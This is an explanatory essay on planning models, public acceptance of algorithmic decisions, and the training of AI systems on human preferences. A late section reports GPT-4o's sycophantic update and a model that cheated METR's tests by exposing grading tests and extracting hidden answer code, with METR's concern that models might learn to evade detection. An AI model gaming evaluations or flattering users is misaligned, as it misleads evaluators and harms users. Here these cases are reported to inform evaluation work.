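A second model gives a reason to keep some AI systems local. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In the model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject. Schmer-Galunder makes a similar point by comparing AI trained mainly on English text to the German spruce forests. Both papers by economists are theoretical, so they show how such losses could happen but don't measure their size.

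### What people add to a plan

Even when a model is good, people have to fill gaps in a plan based on it as they carry it out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how they do this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed people using a photocopier whose built-in help system had a plan for each job and inferred what users were doing from a few signals, such as a pressed button. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to produce the expected signal, the machine went on to the next step, and they could get further from making the copies they wanted.

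Suchman used the term "situated action" for the way people respond to circumstances as they meet them. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan to keep left and then cut between two rocks. Once in the rapids, they rely on skill to deal with currents they could not have predicted. The plan is still useful because it puts them in a good position to use that skill.

Herbert Simon and Alonso Vera replied in 1993 that a computer program can also represent such adjustments if it takes in new information as it runs. That is a fair answer to the claim that only people can adapt, but it doesn't help if the machine has no sensor for what has gone wrong. Scott gives an example from outside computing, the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow every rule exactly. Production can almost stop because it normally depends on shortcuts that nobody has written down.

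A modeller can test a plan before adopting it by asking the people who would carry it out to follow it to the letter for a day, and writing down each point where they have to depart from it to get the work done. Some departures will reveal facts that belong in the model, and others will show where the plan should leave room for judgement.

The test won't reveal everything, so it is also worth checking for common mistakes. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues describe five "traps" for people who design fair machine learning systems. The traps are just as useful for checking a simple model, such as the district health office's plan for clinic days and home visits:

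| Trap | Question to ask | A possible answer at the health office |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | What outside the model determines whether the plan works? | Patients may have no way to get the medicine that the clinic prescribes |
| Portability | Do the figures come from a place like this one? | The estimate of three cases per clinic day comes from a district with better roads |
| Formalism | Does a formula replace an idea that people dispute? | The model treats equal visits to each village as fair, but one village is much sicker |
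| Ripple effect | What will change once the plan is in use? | People wait for clinic day instead of seeking help at once |
| Solutionism | Might something other than this technology work better? | Repairing the road would let people reach the hospital |

A model can't include every answer, and many won't matter. The office can change a doubtful figure and see whether the best plan changes. That works only for omissions somebody has thought of, and the German foresters did not know enough about soil to ask the right question. They could have left part of each forest as mixed woodland, so that later foresters could compare the spruce with it and return to it if they needed to.

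### How smallpox searchers used local knowledge

The campaign against smallpox shows that a central organisation can succeed with a very simple model. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up the campaign in 1967, using a standard vaccine and a cheap forked needle that people could quickly learn to use. It originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries.

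In December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone in eastern Nigeria, so he tried a different strategy. He asked missionaries, who kept in touch by radio, to find out which villages had smallpox, and his team vaccinated people around each outbreak. Other countries adopted this approach. In India, searchers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

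The smallpox campaign's model left out almost everything about the people it protected, but it contained the facts that mattered most. Only humans carry the disease, nearly every case produces a visible rash, and vaccination protects people for years. Searchers needed local knowledge of where the cases were and whom the patients had met, which villagers could give them in a few words. The same approach has been harder to use against polio because most people who catch it have no symptoms, so their neighbours cannot tell searchers who is infected.

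## Putting the answer into effect

The smallpox searchers asked villagers for something easy to give, and hardly anyone had a reason to want the disease to continue. Many other plans leave some people with less than they had before or require people to change their habits. Those people will form a view of what the plan means and of the officials who made it, and they may act on that view in ways the model left out. A plan that is correct in the model can therefore fail when officials announce it.

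### A fine for late parents

Economists and psychologists generally expect people to do less of something once they have to pay for it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The parents' contract did not mention any penalty for lateness.

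For four weeks the researchers only recorded how many parents were late. Then six centres, which they had chosen at random, put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week:

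| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During it (weeks 5–16) | After it (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. But the fine was small. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so late parents got half an hour of childcare at close to the going rate. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. They mention that many American centres charge more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

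They offer two main explanations. One assumes that parents are selfish and calculating. Before the fine, parents did not know how an owner would respond if they were late too often. She might even have excluded their child. When she introduced a fine of 10 shekels, the parents concluded that she would probably do nothing worse. They tested this over the next few weeks by coming late more often, and they still believed it after the fine was removed.

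The other explanation is that the fine changed what it meant to be late. Parents had thought of the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, and people don't like to take advantage of a favour. Once waiting had a price, parents could buy as much of it as they wanted without feeling guilty. This explains the rise in lateness well, but it is less convincing about what happened after the fine ended, when waiting was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

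They could not rule out either explanation, and to fix the problem, a centre would need to know which was right. If parents had learned that the owner was lenient, she could announce that families who are often late will lose their place. If they had stopped seeing lateness as an imposition, it might help more to remind them that it keeps the teacher from going home.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment, again with ten centres. They let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone the managers to ask about it. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further when the fine ended. This time they had records for each family, and the increase was largest among those who had often been late before the fine. The repeat makes the original result more credible, but the same researchers ran both studies.

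Online surveys in 2020 found the opposite. People who imagined themselves as parents at such a centre said they would be late less often if they had to pay a fine, and would go back to their old behaviour when the fine ended. They also showed very little sign that the fine had weakened their sense of obligation. The surveys don't refute the field studies, because people may be bad at predicting how they will behave when they are running late with work still to finish. But they make it unwise to assume that small fines will backfire everywhere.

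### Money for a nuclear waste site

Rewards can also change what an act means. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors makes people less willing to give. In reply, the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed that payment would simply add to the generosity people already had. Analysts who estimate how many people will accept an offer usually make the same assumption.

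Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested it in Switzerland. They asked 305 residents of a community that might have to host a nuclear waste repository whether they would accept one, and 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident each year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

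The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year, and their size made no difference. Interviewers offered more to those who refused, up to $8,700, but only one person changed their mind, so most of them were probably not holding out for more money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and that the payment took away this reason, an effect economists call crowding out.

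The fall of 26 percentage points is also a net figure. If, out of every hundred residents, the money won over five who would otherwise have refused, it must have put off about 31 who would otherwise have agreed.

The result has other possible explanations. People may have taken a generous payment as evidence that the site is dangerous. The same people also heard both questions in succession, and some may have taken the second as a hint to reconsider. A stronger design would randomly choose which people are offered payment.

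Simora's *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines* tested compensation offers in Germany, with about 10,000 observations. Offering money to households made people less willing to accept a new power line nearby, and offering it to their community had no effect. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), a later version of the study, gives two possible reasons for the drop in acceptance. Payment may crowd out people's wish to support the project, or it may alert them to harms they had not thought of.

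Payment doesn't always backfire. In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that some people supported nuclear energy until they faced the prospect of a repository nearby. Economic incentives made this loss of support less common. All these studies recorded what people said about imagined projects, so a government choosing a real site would have to find out how its own residents understand an offer.

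How officials choose the site may matter more than what they pay. Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues asked people to rank imagined ways of choosing a Swiss repository. In three studies, people ranked the cases with a fair process highest and those with a bad outcome lowest, while the way benefits and burdens were shared mattered little. These cases were imagined, but real voters have also insisted on having a say. In 1995 and 2002, voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected plans for the site that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had studied. The search has since moved to another region. In *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, a recent survey for Nagra, the organisation responsible for the project, 66% of respondents across the country said they would accept a deep repository, though most Swiss people live a long way from the chosen site.

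### Bus routes and start times in Boston

In 2017 one research team gave the same city two plans, and only one of them survived. Boston's schools were spending over 10% of their $1 billion budget on transport, and staff worked out the bus routes by hand. The district held a competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe how their algorithm works:

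1. It assigns pupils to stops within a maximum walking distance.
2. It links the stops for each school into bus trips. It does this in several ways, because some sets of trips need fewer buses and others give children shorter rides.
3. It picks one set of trips for each school so that buses can serve as many schools as possible, one after another.
4. It gives each bus its schedule for the day.

The important step is choosing among the sets of trips, since the best routes for one school may leave a bus too far from the next. In the team's tests, considering two sets for each school instead of only the best one improved the results by 20%.

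The algorithm found a way to serve Boston with 530 buses instead of 650. The district removed only 50 in the first year, to make the change easier, and still saved about $5 million. Pupils' average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. According to The 74, an education news site, the computer did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours.

Boston's decision to remove 50 buses instead of 120 looks wise given what happened in Louisville, Kentucky. In 2023 the school district there used a company's AI system to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600. That was a cut of 18%, about the size of the one Boston declined to make at once. *AI bus route fail* (2023) quotes a description of the result as a "transportation disaster" and questions whether AI was to blame. With the same number of pupils, each route would have to carry about 22% more on average, and some routes would be much worse.

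The Boston team also worked on school start times. Under a 1990 policy, schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that buses could make several trips, and groups of schools were supposed to swap times every five years. The district never enforced the swaps. By 2017, primary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. About three-quarters of high-school pupils started before eight, although teenagers find it hard to fall asleep early and doctors recommend that they start at 8:30 or later.

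In December 2017 the city's School Committee voted unanimously for a reform that put pupils' health first. The district then announced new start times that would have left only about 6% of high-school pupils starting before 8:00. Most schools would have had to change their hours, and some primary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the new times within weeks. It kept the routing algorithm, and K-12 Dive reports that the MIT researchers went on working with it.

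Bertsimas, the team's senior member, explained the protest by saying, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." The team had also found it impossible to please everyone. Parents generally preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Giving parents slightly more of what they wanted would have required many more buses.

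Critics were more concerned with how the district had made the decision. About a week after the announcement, Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts asked Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, to sign an article with her. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the article called on policymakers to be more thoughtful and democratic when they use algorithms to change policies that affect residents' lives. Ito did not conclude that the algorithm was the problem. According to EPIC's *Joi Ito on AI and Real World Fairness* (2018), he thought the case exposed issues of privilege and showed the value of making algorithms transparent.

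The bus plan was probably easier to accept because few families lost much. Children rode for about as long as before, and the savings came mainly from better use of the buses. The new start times, however, would have forced thousands of parents to rearrange their work and childcare. Bertsimas and colleagues could say how many buses each timetable needed, but they had no comparable figure for what a family would lose if a six-year-old's school day ended before two in the afternoon. The School Committee had voted for the principle of putting health first, and many parents saw how it would affect them only when the district published the times.

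### The algorithm for England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the Covid pandemic. Pupils still needed grades, particularly for A levels, the exams that decide university places. The education secretary asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual's method for A levels worked like this:

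1. Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought the pupil would have got, and ranked everyone taking the subject at their school from best to worst.
2. Ofqual looked at the grades that the school's pupils had got in that subject over the previous three years.
3. It adjusted this pattern if the new pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
4. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking and ignored the grades that the teachers had proposed.
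5. In very small classes it used the teachers' grades instead, and in fairly small ones it used a mixture.

Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where 10% of pupils usually get an A*, 20% an A, 40% a B and 25% a C, and 5% fail. If the new pupils did as well in earlier exams as past pupils did, two get an A*, four an A, eight a B and five a C. The pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a C.

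Ofqual had a good reason to distrust the teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%. The algorithm kept the share below 28%, so it worked by the standard the government had set.

When Ofqual published the results on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades, around 280,000, were lower than the teachers had proposed. About 3.5% were lower by two grades or more. Private schools gained more than most state schools, partly because their smaller classes let them keep more of their teachers' grades. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

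Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave in. Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although ministers had asked for the restraint on grades that caused much of the trouble. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told a parliamentary committee that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept this way of awarding grades.

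Inaccuracy alone does not explain the anger, because ordinary exams are inaccurate too. Ofqual's earlier research suggests that in some essay subjects, only a little over half of candidates get the grade that a senior examiner would have given them. But pupils who sit an exam can affect the result by working hard, and they can ask for a review if they think the marking is wrong. In 2020 a pupil's grade depended heavily on how older pupils at the same school had done. Pupils who felt sure they would do better than those older pupils had no way to prove it before the results came out.

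The reversal was popular but caused problems of its own. Some teachers had graded much more generously than others, and their pupils now kept the advantage. Universities had to find room for many more students who had met their offers. Most people accepted the new grades, but they may well have been a worse guide to what pupils knew than the grades they replaced.

### Habermas on practical questions

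A decision can be accurate without being legitimate, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explained why technical success cannot supply legitimacy in his essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). By "practical" questions he meant questions about how people should live together, which is close to Aristotle's sense of the word. His argument runs roughly as follows:

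1. People act in two basic ways. In what he calls work, they follow technical rules to get a result. In interaction, they follow shared norms that tell them what to expect of one another.
2. A technical rule is sound if following it brings the result. A norm is valid only if the people it binds understand it and recognise it as binding.
3. Governments in advanced capitalist countries now win support largely by keeping the economy stable and growing. These look like technical tasks, so politics comes to look like a job for experts.
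4. Practical questions then drop out of public discussion. Citizens can choose between teams of administrators, but they no longer discuss what kind of life they want.
5. Better technique cannot make up for this, because a norm gets its validity from agreement. People can reach that agreement only by discussing the norm freely, without anyone being able to dominate the rest.

Habermas called this outlook an ideology because it makes choices look like necessities. In Boston, biologists could establish that teenagers sleep badly when school starts early. But studying sleep cannot settle whether six-year-olds should get up earlier so that teenagers can sleep, which is a practical question in Habermas's sense. His distinction also fits the explanation that the Haifa fine changed what lateness meant to parents, who had been following a norm about not imposing on teachers and could now treat lateness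 as a matter of cost.

A single decision can involve both work and interaction. Planning bus routes also requires judgements about fairness, such as how far a child should have to walk, and the team had to put a limit on walking distance into the algorithm. Habermas's argument is therefore more useful for separating the parts of a decision that experts can settle from those they can't, rather than for assigning whole decisions to one side.

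A more serious difficulty is that people may discuss something freely for years and still disagree, as the parents at a single Boston school probably would. Habermas's defenders can reply that people need only agree on a procedure, and that parents who lose a vote still have reason to accept the result if everyone had a fair hearing. That is sensible, but people may then disagree about what counts as fair. Habermas's essay gives officials little help in deciding who is affected, or when a discussion has gone on long enough for them to act.

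### When protest protects privilege or habit

If a decision needs the agreement of those affected, people who benefit from the present arrangements can block a change by refusing to agree. Boston gives some reason to worry about this. The 1990 policy was meant to share out the good start times, but wealthier neighbourhoods ended up with later start times for their primary schools. When the district surveyed parents about start times, schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. Parents who can take an afternoon off to protest are also likely to have more flexible jobs than those who can't.

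None of this proves that the Boston protest was a defence of privilege. The figures on income and start times describe neighbourhoods, not the people who protested. Poorer parents also had good reasons to object, since a school day that ends early is hardest on a parent who works fixed shifts and can't pay for childcare. Officials could look for several kinds of evidence:

| What to find out | Suggests privilege or habit | Suggests a fair complaint |
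|---|---|---|
| Who objects? | Mostly families who would lose a good start time | Also families whose own start time would improve |
| What would satisfy them? | Only the old timetable | A change that also helps others, such as free after-school care |
| Would they accept the plan if they didn't know which school their child would attend? | Yes | No |
| What happens after a trial? | Families adapt and the objections fade | Parents are still missing shifts and paying for extra care |

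Officials would need to put these questions to a random sample of parents and try especially hard to reach those who ignored the earlier survey. Asking only the parents who attend a public meeting would be a poor substitute. The answers could also show that some parents are both defending an unfair advantage and right that the district consulted people badly.

Asking what people would accept if they didn't know which school they would attend also helps in judging England's exam grades. Most pupils who protested stood to gain from higher grades, so they had a selfish reason to object. But someone who didn't know their school would still have a reason to reject a method that limited strong pupils' grades because of a school's past results. The same person might have rejected the government's solution too, because it rewarded pupils whose teachers had been generous.

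A trial can show whether people are objecting mainly out of habit. Most residents of Stockholm opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one for seven months in 2006, and a majority then voted to keep it. Traffic had fallen noticeably, so some people had probably learned that the charge worked, while others may have just got used to paying. To tell whether people have adapted or only resigned themselves to a change, officials have to measure the harm that people predicted as well as their opinions. For school start times, this would mean recording how much teenagers sleep, what parents spend on childcare and how many working hours parents lose.

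A trial would have been harder to arrange in Boston than it was in Stockholm. Boston's schools share buses, so if the district changed the hours of a few schools for a term, it might have to change the hours of others too.

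## Training AI systems toward human goals

The MIT team that planned Boston's bus routes could give its algorithm a clear objective because buses are easy to count. Chatbot developers want answers that are helpful, honest and safe, but nobody has a formula for those qualities. Training is an optimisation and still needs a quantity to increase, so developers usually have people judge sample answers, then turn those judgements into a score. Alignment, which means making an AI system act according to human intentions or values, depends heavily on how well that score represents what people want.

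### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. That alone doesn't make it good at answering questions, so developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide the method into three steps:

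1. Comparisons: the language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. Reward model: a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts people's choices. The probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% will choose the higher-scoring answer.
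3. Optimisation: developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference model is usually a copy of the language model from before this step, and β sets how heavily the optimisation penalises drifting from it. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, so without the penalty, training could lead to strange text that happens to score well, much as Dantzig's diet program arrived at vinegar. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but have the same best solution.

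### What training does to disagreement

Suppose developers ask people to compare two answers to a question about reducing income inequality. One recommends a higher minimum wage and the other more job training, and 60% of people prefer the first.

1. The reward model needs a gap in scores that predicts a 60% share. That gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.
2. The best solution to the optimisation multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.
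3. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the minimum wage are e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 to 1.
4. The trained model therefore recommends the minimum wage 57.7/58.7 ≈ 98.3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds for the majority answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
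| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | practically always |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the best solution is to give the top-scoring answer every time.

The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had recommended job training 90% of the time, the trained model would recommend the minimum wage about 87% of the time instead of 98.3%. If it never gave one of the answers, no reward could make the trained model give that answer, because zero times anything is zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case "preference collapse".

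Whether the majority answer should win so often depends on why people disagreed, which can't be determined from a record of the answers they picked. If the other 40% misread the question, the model should ignore their answers. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random noise. But if the 40% thought about the question and believe in job training, the model has turned an ongoing political disagreement into something close to a fixed opinion.

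Overweighting the majority can also make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that needs coordinates, given to a model whose raters preferred another technique 60% of the time. The model may keep trying the popular technique and failing. They propose a method that splits the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of answers separately from the distance to the reference model. In principle, the method can match a 60/40 split exactly. In their experiments, it worked best between exact matching and the standard method, because answer quality began to fall when they asked for too much variety.

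A model that nearly always gives the same answer can still be balanced, because a single answer can set out the case for both policies. Most raters might even prefer such an answer. For training to favour it, developers would have to include balanced answers in the comparisons, and raters would have to reward balance over agreement with their own views.

The scores also count heads without measuring how much anyone cares. A split of 60 to 40 gives a gap of 0.405 even if the 60 have a mild preference and the 40 are appalled. (Arrow's problem of cycles doesn't stop the calculation either: given the three councillors who ranked a clinic, a bus service and a park, the reward model would score all three options equally.)

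### Whose judgements go into the training

The 60% and 40% are shares of the people developers asked, who may be very different from the people who later use the system. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see where the values came from. Of these papers, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not name a particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated answers. Most of these used fewer than 100 people, though one used 13,000.

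These figures are rough. Smart and colleagues reviewed papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers, most of them about learning from human feedback or preferences, so the sample was likely to contain a lot of work on preferences. The reviewers also agreed with one another only about 64% of the time on the question about the number of raters. But even if twice as many papers reported that number as the review found, more than a third would still not report it.

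Some of the papers used hardly any human raters, because their researchers considered people too slow, expensive or unreliable, and had language models compare the answers instead. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans". A machine judge costs little and can apply a written standard to millions of answers, but it can also erase disagreement from the data. If the judge has learned to choose the majority answer 98% of the time, the next reward model will be trained on a 98/2 split where people were divided 60/40. The gap in scores grows from 0.405 to ln 49 ≈ 3.9, and with β at 0.1 the trained model almost never gives the minority answer. Developers could prevent this by using human raters for the questions that divide people.

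### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Collecting feedback from far more people does not solve the problem if they reward the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

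OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the scores for two possible replies are:

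| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with weights 90/10 | Total with weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the primary signal's weight falls below 62.5%. Neither signal has changed, and the thumbs-up signal may still be useful for finding replies that are rude or wrong.

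Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because users liked the update. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces the company's first statement, adds that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up, for example, doesn't record whether the user later regrets the advice.

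OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers, and promised to block future launches over such concerns even if the measurements look good. This is sensible, but one case in which testers were right doesn't show how often they are. Formulas have often predicted outcomes at least as well as experts, and testers who dislike every change of tone would block good updates too. It would be better to treat a disagreement between testers and measurements as a reason to look for what the measurements have missed. In this case, a few hundred conversations with people who had bad plans might have revealed it.

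### How to score a model that cheats

Developers also need to know what a trained model can do, but a model may raise its test score without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test used over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

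METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended on what METR did with such attempts:

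| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as robust. A company deciding what work to give the model would want to count cheating as failure, because it can't use a faked result. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the cheating attempts as successes may make the estimate too high, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Excluding the attempts removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

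METR found the cheating partly reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. OpenAI had also monitored its own use of the model and told METR about incidents. METR reasoned that if these practices exposed cheating, they would probably expose something worse. It would be more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret without access to OpenAI's internal systems.

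OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Asking what a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They reject the assumptions that preferences represent people's values adequately, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that an AI system should therefore maximise one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. If they are right, better information about what users prefer may not be enough to fix the trouble with GPT-4o.

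One objection to inferring what people want from their behaviour is that we must already know how good they are at getting it. A man who eats cake every night may love cake, or he may be trying to give it up and failing, and his behaviour fits both explanations equally well. Another objection is that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and may not have a complete ranking to discover. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so, like a utility function, it ranks options even when a person has no ranking of them, as may be the case for someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

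One proposal is to align each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. A pupil who asks a tutoring program for help with an equation may prefer the answer, while a good tutor would give a hint. Developers could still train the program on comparisons, but they would ask raters which reply a good tutor would give instead of which reply they like. People with different tastes may well agree about that. This approach works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because someone might use it as both a tutor and a friend, and people have had much less time to work out what to expect of such an assistant than of a tutor.

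In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to change how developers represent values. They argue that a list of preferences mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, the list shows only a difference of taste. If the groups gave their reasons, the first might say that free speech helps people find the truth and the second that some speech destroys others' dignity, and each could then respond to the other's argument.

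Their alternative is "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include what a value is for and how it relates to other values and to shared norms. The word "thick" comes from philosophy and anthropology. Schmer-Galunder explains it with Gilbert Ryle's example of an eye that closes quickly. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick one identifies it as a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. Similarly, a record of someone scrolling through social media for three hours doesn't show whether they were enjoying their friends' company or looking for it without finding it.

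Edelman and colleagues also want to align institutions. In their example, a user's wish for connection becomes "engagement" in a recommendation system, "daily active users" at the company and "quarterly revenue" in the market. A system that served the user better might be shut down for losing money, and changing the reward model alone would not prevent that.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and with few working examples it is too early to judge how well they perform. The approach also gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which values count as lasting. Edelman and colleagues want a model of value to distinguish a lasting value from a passing fad or an addiction, and suggest asking what people would endorse after reflection. Many people would endorse being told that they scroll too much, but someone who spends every weekend on a computer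 game may have decided on reflection that this is how they want to live. A system that classed the game as an addiction would overrule them. Preferences are crude partly because they don't require anyone to make that distinction. That is an advantage in a kidney exchange, which Edelman and colleagues list as an example of the preference approach, because everyone there wants much the same thing.

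### Anthropic's constitution

Developers can also write down what they want in ordinary language. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours cultivating good judgement in a model over giving it clear rules and procedures. The previous version was a list of separate principles, but Anthropic had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons behind such principles to behave well in situations nobody has foreseen.

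Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to recommend a therapist whenever a user mentions being sad. It would do so even for someone whose dog died that morning and who wants help writing a few words to read at the burial. A model that has learned why the rule exists could notice that the user's grief is ordinary. But rules make behaviour more predictable. Anyone can check whether the chatbot mentioned a therapist, while two reasonable people might disagree about whether it judged the user's mood correctly.

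Anthropic has kept some fixed rules where mistakes would be worst, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Azar also reports that the company uses the constitution in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank Claude's responses. Claude's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the people who wrote the constitution and on the model's ability to interpret it.

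Shortly before the new version of Claude's constitution appeared, Edelman and colleagues objected that developers who put values into plain text leave the model to work out what they mean. In their view, vague principles fail in new situations and then need constant patching. Explaining the reasons behind a principle partly answers this objection by giving the model something to reason from, but developers still can't be sure that it will draw the conclusions they intended. Shany, a human rights scholar, asks in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) what could follow, in surveillance or armed conflict, from the constitution's failure to name human rights explicitly. Naming them would also give outsiders a standard that the company did not write.

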